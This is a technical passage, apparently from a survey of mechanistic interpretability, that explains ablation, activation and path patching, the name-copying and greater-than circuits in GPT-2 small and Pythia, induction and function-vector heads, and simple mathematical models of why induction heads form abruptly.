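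The type of ablation matters here too. Rushing and Nanda looked at one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The LayerNorm scaling factor fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes increased the correct token's logit even though the head had been raising it. In Pythia, the heads and the MLP of a layer work in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm could have responded to removing that head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair.

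Another part of the apparent repair comes from components that normally counteract the head. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's top prediction. Suppose a head adds 2 to a token's logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.6 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 1.4 instead of 2. The difference of 0.6 looks like repair, but no component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda traced such effects to small sets of neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt. They also note that researchers have explained the backup name-movers partly as a by-product of copy suppression, which counteracts the name-movers in a similar way.

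This kind of opposition seems to be common even in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and OLMo, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between the two outputs was about −0.2, where 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they point in opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Weakening a layer therefore also weakens the correction, which would look like self-repair.

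The finding can't explain every case, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, and Wang and colleagues found backup name-movers in GPT-2 small. Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers, so their result doesn't show how much removing a single head would change the correction. The result still complicates comparisons between checkpoints. In OLMo 7B, there was no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers 5% of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by 21%. If removing a head does less damage at a later checkpoint, one reason may be that other layers now respond differently to the removal.

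### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

Redundancy and self-repair are good reasons to remove many heads at once. Yin and Steinhardt did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. They removed the 1% to 20% of heads with the highest induction scores or the highest function-vector scores, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

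In the simplest version, removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy most. Removing induction heads lowered it less, but still more than removing random heads. The gap between the two types narrowed as more heads were removed, perhaps because the two sets overlapped more, since function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally. The results were similar when they replaced the heads'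 outputs with zeros or with the output of another head chosen at random.

The token-loss difference, by contrast, changed more when induction heads were removed than when function-vector heads were removed in models with at least 345 million parameters, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

In the smallest models, removing either type of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Olsson and colleagues, who considered the evidence strong that induction heads contribute to this difference in small models with MLPs. The methods differ in several ways, and random removal may be a demanding comparison in a small model. Randomly removing 20% of the 48 heads in Pythia-70m takes out about ten, which could easily include a previous-token head or an induction head.

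The main result for few-shot accuracy seems solid, but the comparison favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt select those heads because inserting their output helps the model answer few-shot prompts correctly, so it isn't surprising that removing them lowers few-shot accuracy. They select induction heads by attention on random tokens, which doesn't guarantee any effect on the output. However, they use different tasks for selection and testing, so the result isn't an artefact of particular tasks. A more even comparison would select induction heads by their measured effect on copying.

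Few-shot accuracy holds up when only the *pure* induction heads are ablated, so these heads aren't needed for most of the tasks. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the apparent effect of induction heads came mostly from heads with both properties. The ablations don't show which of the two behaviours makes such a head useful, because ablating a head removes everything it does.

### Tasks that do need induction heads

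Induction heads matter much more when the model has to continue a repeated pattern. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on sequences built from random tokens. In a simple version, the chunks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" repeat many times in random order. Since "c" is followed by "a" in one chunk and by "b" in another, the model has to identify which chunk it is in before it can copy the right next token.

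Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all induction heads to zero at once. The two smaller models fell to chance level. The largest did much worse but stayed above chance, perhaps because some heads that didn't qualify as induction heads had also learned to attend to the right successor. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen heads of other types did little or no damage.

These results fit those of Yin and Steinhardt better than they might seem to. In Saanum and colleagues' sequences, the next token has nearly always appeared earlier in the context, whereas most few-shot tasks require an answer that can't be copied from the context. Whether a given model needs its induction heads therefore depends on the task.

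Removing only the head with the highest induction score gives less consistent results. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) zero-ablated this head in eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and compared the damage to copying with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. The damage was 9.6 standard deviations above the random-head average in OPT-125m, 4.3 in Pythia-160m and 2.1 in Pythia-410m. In the GPT-2 models, the effect was weak or not statistically significant.

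With 24 random heads, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 25, or 0.04, and all three of these models reach it. The p-values therefore show only that removing the induction head did more damage than removing any of the random heads. The standard deviations are a better guide to how much more.

GPT-2's induction heads may still be important despite the weak effect of removing one. The top head in every model had an induction score of at least 0.87, and Adler and colleagues found at least three strong induction heads in GPT-2 small. Removing one of three similar heads could have little effect because the other two still do the same job. Removing all three together would be a simple test.

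Saldaña Ulloa also removed the whole MLP in the same layer as the induction head, which damaged copying about as much as removing the head did, or more. In Pythia-70m, removing the MLP lowered the copying measure by 2.16 points, and removing the head lowered it by 1.41. Part of the reason may be that an MLP is much larger than a head, so removing it disturbs the later layers more. But the result does show that the head's 1.41 is not its share of the model's copying ability, because when two components are both essential, removing either one can destroy nearly all of the performance.

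A further check by Saldaña Ulloa helps rule out general damage to the model. Pythia-160m predicts real words better than impossible strings of letters. Removing the top induction head left this advantage at 100.9% of its original size, so the ablation hurt copying but not this other ability. Random-head controls can't provide this evidence, because they show only that other heads matter less for the same task.

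### An essential head with a low induction score

In the models described so far, removing the heads that looked most like induction heads had the largest effect. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, found an exception in a model much like that of Singh and colleagues. It is also a two-layer attention-only transformer that reads pairs of character images with labels. Here, the label indicates which of the two characters ranks higher in an ordering that changes with every sequence. The model then receives one of these pairs again and has to repeat its label, so it can solve the task by matching the pair and copying the label.

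Every second-layer head became more induction-like when the model learned the task. Head 4 had low induction strength at the end, yet removing it alone badly damaged performance. Removing any other single head made little difference. Geerts and colleagues then kept only Head 4 and each of the other heads in turn. The stronger the second head's induction pattern, the better the model performed.

They suggest that Head 4 routes essential information while the other heads redundantly perform the matching. This would explain both results, but the ablations don't show what that information is, or whether Head 4 routes any. Head 4 might mainly add a constant vector without which the other heads' outputs are too small or too far off-centre to produce the right label. Replacing Head 4's output with its average would distinguish the two explanations, because the model would still perform well if it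 needed only the constant.

Whatever Head 4 does, a researcher who chose which heads to ablate by their induction scores would have skipped it, even though it is the most important head. Removing each head in turn avoids this mistake and takes little compute in small models, but it still misses heads whose function other heads can take over.

### Why ablation doesn't show how a circuit formed

A well-controlled ablation can show that a trained model relies on a head for a particular task, but not how the model came to rely on it, because the weights stay fixed during the test. It also misses heads that mattered only earlier in training, such as L15H7 in Pythia-1B, which once handled verb agreement.

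Pythia-160m may contain a similar case. The top induction head that Saldaña Ulloa removed, L4H6, has the same label as the head that Tigges and colleagues found was a name-mover only early in training. If both studies used the same version of the model, removing this head from the finished model shows its current role in copying but not its earlier role as a name-mover.

Repeating the ablation at every checkpoint, as Olsson and colleagues did, would reveal such changes of role, but each ablation shows only which heads the model relies on at that checkpoint.

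Even if removing a head from a trained model destroys an ability, the model might have acquired that ability without the head. The later layers were trained with the head in place, so they learned to use its output, and little in training pushed them to work without it. If the head had been missing from the start, training would have adjusted all the other weights to its absence, whereas ablation leaves them unchanged.

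A small effect is equally ambiguous. Singh and colleagues could remove seven of the eight second-layer heads from their trained model and still get 98% of answers right. Those seven heads might still have made the task easier to learn, and the only way to find out is to train the model without them.

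## Testing whether one head depends on another

Ablating a head changes what every later component reads. If performance falls, the model relies on the head, but this doesn't show which later heads used its output. Patching methods can show this because they replace only part of the information flowing through the model.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses a clean input, which is a normal example of the task, and a corrupted input, which is nearly identical but lacks the information that determines the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as three runs of the model: one on the clean input, one on the corrupted input, and one in which a component's activation comes from the other run while everything else proceeds normally. The researcher then measures how much the output changes.

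The swap can go in two directions. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. The two tests can give different results. If two heads both carry the answer and later layers need only one of them, noising either head changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the answer. If later layers need both heads, noising either one destroys the answer, and denoising only one doesn't restore it.

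Noising is a form of resample ablation in which the second text differs from the first in only one respect. The effect therefore shows what kind of information the head carries, but not where that information goes next.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to measure a single connection, from a sender to a receiver. The sender is a head. The receiver can be another head's queries, keys or values, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. To test whether head A affects the queries of head B, one proceeds as follows:

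1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted input, and save every head's output from both runs.
2. Run the clean input again with every head frozen at its clean output, except A, which gets its corrupted output. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the query that B would now compute. Since all other heads are frozen, only A's direct influence on B, including any influence through MLPs, can have changed it.
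4. Run the clean input once more, give B the recorded query, and let everything after B recompute.
5. Measure the change in the logit difference between the two names, and average it over more than 200 pairs of inputs.

Suppose ordinary activation patching of head A lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.0, but patching only the path from A to head B's queries lowers it to 2.6. In that case, the model relies heavily on A, but most of A's effect doesn't pass through B's queries.

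Freezing the heads also limits self-repair. If the receiver is the final residual stream, backup heads can't respond to the change in the sender, so the result is closer to the sender's direct effect than what an ordinary ablation measures, although LayerNorm and the MLPs can still respond.

### The name-copying circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", working backwards from the output. The corrupted sentences had three different random names, so they no longer determined who received the drink.

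When the final residual stream was the receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0, the name-movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, these heads put 59% of their attention on the correct name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (a correlation above 0.81). Their copy scores were above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching L10H7 or L11H10, the negative name-movers, raised the logit difference.

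Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that make the name-movers attend to Mary. They tested the name-movers' queries, because the values seem to contain just the name being copied, and Mary occurs too early in the sentence for the keys there to contain much information about the task. Four heads had a clear effect through the queries: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Patching all four paths at once made the name-movers attend less to Mary and more to the first "John". This is direct evidence that the name-movers depend on these four heads, which are the S-inhibition heads.

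#### Two signals for avoiding John

The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John". Their outputs could mark either the name John or the position where "John" first occurred as the one to avoid. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Swapping John and Mary in the first clause inverts the position signal, because the first "John" is now where "Mary" was. Changing the names but keeping their positions makes the name signal random. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

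| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Here each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for a random name. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name signal. Outputs from sentences with a longer opening worked just as well (3.57 compared with 3.56), so the position signal is probably relative, something like how many tokens ago "John" last occurred.

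The S-inhibition heads carry the position of the first "John" but don't attend to it directly, so an earlier head must have already written that information at the second "John". This is value composition, in which a later head copies content that an earlier head supplied.

#### Where the position signal comes from

Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads, all active at the second "John". L0H1 and L3H0 are duplicate-token heads, which attend to the first "John". L5H5 and L6H9 attend to the token after it, "and", as induction heads would. These two heads also have two of the model's five highest induction scores on repeated random tokens.

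Patching the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore supply the position signal but almost none of the name signal.

Unexpectedly, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where John first occurred. If the induction heads only copied the token they attended to, they would promote "and". Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the output encodes this position. They also didn't check from the weights that the duplicate-token heads copy position information, so there is better evidence that these connections exist than for how they work.

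The last step was to patch the induction heads' keys at "and". Two heads, L2H2 and L4H11, had a significant effect. They are also the two heads that attend most strongly to the previous token on random text. When the induction heads' *queries* were patched instead, no head had a significant effect. In these sentences, GPT-2 small's induction heads therefore use the standard mechanism rather than the pointer-arithmetic version.

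Separating keys from values can also show that one head has opposite effects. The two duplicate-token heads help through the S-inhibition heads' values, but their effect through the keys has the opposite sign. Activation patching would have combined the two effects into one number. Three other heads, L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9, help through the keys. Their attention patterns are less clear, so Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" duplicate-token and induction heads.

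### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads together explain the model's behaviour, which the effects of individual connections don't establish. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using averages from sentences with the same template, each containing three different names. This preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about which name is repeated.

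Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit alone. Faithfulness is measured by the gap between them, which is 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's 3.56. Because $F$ is an average, the gap can be small even if the circuit and the model behave differently on individual sentences.

Faithfulness can also be high when the circuit omits something important. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms and needs only one. Either mechanism alone is faithful, but an explanation that includes only one is incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete if it continues to match the model after any set $K$ of the circuit's heads has been removed from both:

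$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets $K$, so only a sample could be tested. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But a search for bad cases, adding one head at a time to $K$, produced differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The model must therefore contain some relevant mechanism that the circuit leaves out.

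Faithfulness alone doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads, had a logit difference only 0.1 from the model's, closer than the full circuit's. Wang and colleagues exposed its omissions by removing whole classes of heads. When they removed all three name-movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over, but the small circuit had no backup heads to compensate.

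Minimality asks whether every head $v$ belongs in the circuit. A head passes if, for some set $K$ of other heads, removing it as well makes a difference:

$$\left| F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \right|$$

With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, for example, removing L8H10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24, a drop equal to 22% of the model's original 3.56. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1%, though some only barely. The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so a head can pass this test without helping the circuit under the conditions tested. With the other two name-movers gone, removing L9H6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

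Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model avoids John because his name is repeated, repeating Mary's name should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the added text alone didn't cause the errors. They admit that one could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result is stronger evidence that the model detects repetition than it is for the role of any particular head.

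### The same connections at later checkpoints

Name-copying in Pythia survives the turnover of individual heads. Tigges and colleagues used path patching to check whether the connections between the *types* of head survive as well. For each receiver $R$, they divided the effect of the heads of the expected type, $T$, by the effect of all the heads $U$ that could influence it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{h \in T} |\Delta_{h \to R}|}{\sum_{h \in U} |\Delta_{h \to R}|}$$

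$\Delta_{h \to R}$ is the change in the logit difference from patching the path from $h$ to $R$.

In an invented example, patching the paths from four S-inhibition heads to the name-movers changes the logit difference by −0.9, −0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, so the absolute changes total 2.0. The absolute changes for all other earlier heads total 0.5. The score is $2.0/2.5 = 80\%$. It would still be 80% if every effect were half as large, because it measures the expected heads' share of the total influence, not its strength.

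Tigges and colleagues calculated three such scores:

- the share of the heads' direct effect on the output that comes from name-movers and copy-suppression heads;
- the share of the effect on the name-movers that comes from S-inhibition heads;
- the share of the effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and the first score was above 70%. None changed dramatically after the circuit formed. Pythia-160m's scores stayed level even when L4H6 stopped being a name-mover. The researchers identified the heads again at each checkpoint, so another head could take over a role without lowering the score. This is good evidence that the algorithm can persist when the heads that carry it out change.

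The evidence for the third score is weaker than for the others. To count as an S-inhibition head, a head had to pass three tests based on its position signal. For the third score, a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, although the researchers also inspected its attention pattern. Many heads may be above average without having a clear role. The researchers also began measuring only when every type of head was present, so we can't tell from the scores in what order the connections formed.

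Pythia-160m's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, but the larger models' circuits have them. This fits the analysis of GPT-2 small, in which induction heads and duplicate-token heads both supply the position signal, so a model could plausibly get this signal from induction heads alone.

### Which previous-token heads feed which induction heads

To trace connections between heads in the two-layer model that learned to match characters and labels, Singh and colleagues removed first-layer heads in two ways. One was pattern-preserving ablation. The other preserved the second layer's values instead, so that removing a head could matter only by changing where later heads attend. The table gives the model's accuracy after each ablation.

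| First-layer heads removed | Attention patterns preserved | Values preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1, 2 and 5 (previous-token heads) | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

In the top row, pattern-preserving ablation makes the previous-token heads look useless. The bottom row shows that the induction heads also depend on other first-layer heads for what they copy. Much of the relevant content passes through a first-layer head before the induction heads copy it, whereas in the simplest description of induction they copy the label's own embedding. Of these first-layer heads, head 6 contributes the most.

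To find out which previous-token head feeds which induction head, Singh and colleagues first removed one first-layer head at a time. Only Head 2 had a strong effect. Since redundancy could be hiding the others, they then kept just one head in each layer, while preserving the second layer's values. A model that guesses between the two labels in the sequence gets 50% right, so a pair with a higher accuracy has a working connection. They found these:

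| Previous-token head | Induction heads it can support |
|---|---|
| Head 1 | Head 3 |
| Head 2 | Heads 1, 2 and 3 |
| Head 5 | Heads 1 and 3 |

The best pair, previous-token Head 2 with induction Head 3, reached 90%. Induction Head 3 can use any of the three previous-token heads, and previous-token Head 2 can support three induction heads, so the wiring is many-to-many. Like keeping a single head, this test may overstate what each connection contributes in the full model.

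One might hope to read these connections from the weights instead. A common measure, the composition score, compares the matrix with which the earlier head writes, $W_O^{(1)}$, and the matrix with which the later head reads its keys, $W_K^{(2)}$:

$$\frac{\| W_K^{(2)} W_O^{(1)} \|_F}{\| W_K^{(2)} \|_F \, \| W_O^{(1)} \|_F}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to. It picked out the strongest connections, such as those from Head 2, but Singh and colleagues found it much noisier than the ablations, perhaps partly because it treats all directions alike, including those the model rarely uses.

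### The greater-than circuit and successor heads

Attention heads perform most of the identified computation in the circuits above, but the greater-than task depends more on MLPs. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied this task in GPT-2 small in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. The model put 81.7 percentage points more probability on end years above the start year than on other end years.

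To corrupt the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", they changed 1732 to 1701, which makes nearly every two-digit ending valid. They treated each MLP as a separate sender or receiver, so they could distinguish a head's influence through MLP 9 from its influence through MLP 10. Wang and colleagues had counted routes through MLPs as part of a head's direct effect.

The last four MLPs, 8 to 11, and L9H1 had the largest direct effects on the output. These MLPs need heads to bring the start year to the end of the prompt. MLP 9 relied on L9H1, and MLP 8 relied on six heads (L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8 and L8H11). The later MLPs relied mainly on the earlier ones.

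The circuit's heads attend from the final "17" to the start year, "32", and supply it to the MLPs, which make the comparison. Hanna and colleagues found that such heads raise the logit of "32" above that of every other token. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years above 32, and MLP 11 mainly promotes roughly the first 50 of them.

L5H5 and L6H9 are also the two main induction heads in the name-copying circuit. Their presence here makes sense because GPT-2 splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so at the second "17", an induction head attends to the "32" that followed the first.

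To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the normal prompt only to the connections they had identified and the 1701 prompt to all others. The probability difference was still 72.7%. When they reversed the two prompts, it fell to −36.6%. This tests the connections more strictly than the faithfulness test of the name-copying circuit did, because that test left all connections between the retained heads intact.

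The role of successor heads, which Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia's circuits for this task, is much less clear. A head that responds to "32" by promoting "33" would make one correct answer more likely, and the greater-than bias that Gould and colleagues found in successor heads could do the same for others. But the heads that Hanna and colleagues describe in GPT-2 small promote "32" itself, so at least one model can do most of this task without relying on attention heads to increment.

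Tigges and colleagues published connection scores only for indirect object identification, so it is unknown whether Pythia's successor heads write valid years directly to the output, supply information to MLPs, or both. Path patching from the main successor head, first to the output and then to each later MLP, would distinguish these possibilities.

### How the corrupted input and the metric affect the result

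Patching can reveal a component only if its output differs between the two inputs. The 1701 prompt has the same noun and the same century as the original, so patching a head that encodes how long wars usually last would have no effect. The sentences with three random names should also be completed with a name, so patching with them won't find the heads that make the model predict one.

The corrupted input also affects the size of the result. In the table of signals above, making the S-inhibition heads' name signal random lowers the logit difference by 1.10, while inverting it lowers the difference by 1.78. The same signal looks 60% more important when it is inverted than when it is made random. The choice of corrupted input can even hide a connection. If a researcher changed only the names and kept their positions, the duplicate-token heads would seem to send almost no signal to the S-inhibition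 heads.

The logit difference also misses changes that affect both names' logits equally. Suppose Mary has a probability of 49% and John 1.4%, and a patch lowers both logits by 2. The difference stays the same, although Mary's probability falls to about 12%. Probabilities would show this change, but Tigges and colleagues preferred logits where possible because they may be better at revealing components that make the right answer less likely. They used probabilities for the greater-than task because it has many correct answers.

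### Several circuits can pass the same test

Even with a fixed task and metric, an automated search can find different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some other tokens and then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The researchers drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or sampled them according to their frequency in the training text. They ran the search three times for each model under each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

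The ACDC algorithm starts with the whole model and repeatedly removes the connections whose corruption has the least effect. The circuits it found differed between token-frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. This might mean that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

But the connections found for only one band usually helped with the other bands too. In every model larger than 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands also produced the results that a shared mechanism would predict. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits. When a model can do without any one of several connections, small differences in the examples can determine which ones the search removes first.

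To check whether the method could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components, and the method detected the difference. The method could still have missed very small differences between frequency bands, or specialisation at particular token positions.

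How researchers test a circuit matters just as much. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every selected component, even if the search selected only one of those connections. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore pass the looser test because of connections outside the proposed explanation.

The variation between searches could also explain some of the low Jaccard similarities between checkpoints. Repeating the search at each checkpoint would show how much. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most repeated searches.

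### From a connection to its history

Path patching, like ablation, can't show what a head needed in order to form. In Singh and colleagues' model, for example, induction Head 3 can work with any of three previous-token heads, so it might have formed even if any one of them had been missing.

Pythia-160m learned indirect object identification, although its circuit contains no duplicate-token heads. Those heads are therefore probably not necessary for learning the task, even though GPT-2 small uses them to perform it. This evidence is weak because duplicate-token heads could have contributed before the final circuit formed, and the two models also differ in architecture and training data.

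## Mathematical models of why induction heads form abruptly

An induction circuit needs a previous-token signal, a head that matches the current token against that signal, and an output matrix that turns the attended token into a prediction. None of these parts helps much with induction unless the other two work, which may explain the long wait and the sudden jump. Gradient descent strengthens a part in proportion to how much a small improvement in it would lower the loss. While the other parts are weak, improving one barely lowers the loss, so every part grows slowly at first.

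### Three factors that are useful only together

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure how well the three parts work, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The circuit's output is their product, and the output should be 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

If training follows the gradient in very small steps, $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and the equations for $b$ and $c$ have the same form. With $b$ and $c$ both at 0.01, $a$ grows by only 0.0001 per unit of time. At $a = b = c = 0$ nothing moves at all, although the loss is far from its minimum. Such a point is called a saddle point, and training that starts near one stays on a plateau until it has moved far enough away.

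Singh and colleagues used a three-factor version of this model in which $a$, $b$ and $c$ are vectors. They extended a model by Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022), who argued that the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly because several components have to work at the same time. One can solve the model by hand if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are single numbers instead of vectors.

Start every free factor at 0.01 and fix the others at 1. The free factors stay equal, so one variable $x$ describes them all. With $n$ free factors, $dx/dt = x^{n-1}(1-x^n)$, and the time until the product reaches one half is the integral of $dx$ divided by that rate. For one, two and three free factors this gives

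$$t_1 = \int_{0.01}^{0.5} \frac{dx}{1-x} = \ln\frac{0.99}{0.5} \approx 0.7$$

$$t_2 = \int_{0.01}^{0.707} \frac{dx}{x(1-x^2)} = \left[\ln\frac{x}{\sqrt{1-x^2}}\right]_{0.01}^{0.707} \approx 4.6$$

$$t_3 = \int_{0.01}^{0.794} \frac{dx}{x^2(1-x^3)} = \int_{0.01}^{0.794} \left(\frac{1}{x^2} + \frac{x}{1-x^3}\right) dx \approx 98.7 + 0.4 \approx 99$$

The upper limits are the values of $x$ at which $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ equal one half. Nearly all of $t_3$ comes from the term $1/x^2$, which is large only while $x$ is small, so with three free factors the wait is roughly one divided by the starting value. Halving the starting value adds another 100 units to this wait, compared with only 0.7 when there are two free factors.

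With three factors, the loss curve has the same shape as the phase change. The product takes about 95 units of time to reach 0.01, while the loss falls by only 2%. The product then rises to 0.9 in the next five units. With one free factor, the loss has no plateau and falls fastest at the start.

This model explains the sudden drop without a sudden cause. The factors grow throughout the plateau, but their product is too small for that growth to be visible. This fits the finding in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* that the training samples with the most influence on induction heads are spread evenly over training, even though the induction scores jump.

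The model also predicts that the circuit should form sooner if one part is supplied in advance. If $a$ starts at 0.5 and the other two at 0.01, the product reaches one half after about 8 units of time instead of 99. Consistent with this, the phase change came earlier when Olsson and colleagues used smeared keys, which gave every head some previous-token information from the start.

#### Where the product model is too simple

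The time units don't translate into training steps, and the factor of 20 between two and three free parts depends on the starting value and on the use of plain gradient descent. Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still move at a normal speed. If each factor grew at a constant speed, the product would reach 0.06 halfway to the jump, compared with less than 0.00001 under plain gradient descent. The product would still rise late, but the plateau would be much less flat.

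A more important assumption is that each part is useful only in this circuit. In ordinary text, a previous-token head is useful by itself, so it has its own gradient and can form without an induction head. The model also assumes the mutual dependence it is meant to explain. It shows that such a dependence would produce a plateau and a drop, but not that a real induction head has three parts that depend on each other in this way. Singh and colleagues tested whether it does by holding parts of a circuit fixed during training.

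### Early proofs trained one part at a time

The first theoretical results on real attention layers simplified training by treating the parts one after another. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences of characters with the statistics of Shakespeare's text, except that within each sequence, a few trigger characters were each always followed by the same character. That character differed from sequence to sequence. A two-layer transformer learned to predict these characters with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

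For their analysis, Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values and trained only three: the first layer's attention, the second layer's attention and the second layer's output. When they froze some of these three for the first 300 steps, the attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned. The output matrix could learn alone, while attention was still spread almost evenly, because the right character always occurs somewhere in the context and even an average over the whole context contains a weak trace of it.

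They then proved that three gradient steps can build the whole mechanism, the first on the output matrix, the second on the second layer's attention and the third on the first layer's. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified set-up and embeddings with a high enough dimension to be nearly orthogonal. It also fixes the order of the steps in advance, so it shows that learning from the top down works, but not that ordinary training has to proceed this way.

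Several other theories followed within about a year:

- Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, modelled an induction head with three parameters that set the attention scores directly, without deriving them from a transformer's weights.
- Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) showed that a two-layer transformer can learn to continue a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each token depends only on the one before, through a staged training process.
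- Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) also studied training that proceeds in stages, layer by layer.
- Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on Markov chains whose rules changed with every sequence. The models first predicted all tokens equally, then predicted whichever tokens were frequent in the context, and finally switched abruptly to what had followed the current token before.

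In the experiment by Edelman and colleagues, the loss plateaus after the model learns a partial solution, counting tokens, rather than at its starting value. They found evidence that this simpler solution may delay the better one, an effect the product model lacks. A model that already predicts frequent tokens makes fewer of the errors that would train an induction head.

### From 28D² weights to 19 numbers

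Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a transformer whose parts all train at once. The model reads $N$ items, each followed by its label, then reads one of the items again and has to give its label. An ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned this task, and its learned weights had a simple structure. In the first layer, for example, almost all the structure served to make each position attend to the previous one.

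They therefore designed a simpler transformer with the same abilities. Each attention layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so that nothing overlaps. One matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices, and there are no value matrices. A final linear layer produces the answer, and the loss is the squared error. Items and labels are random vectors with $D$ components. Each item also carries a random position vector, and its label carries the same vector with its two halves swapped, so that the model can learn to match labels to items.

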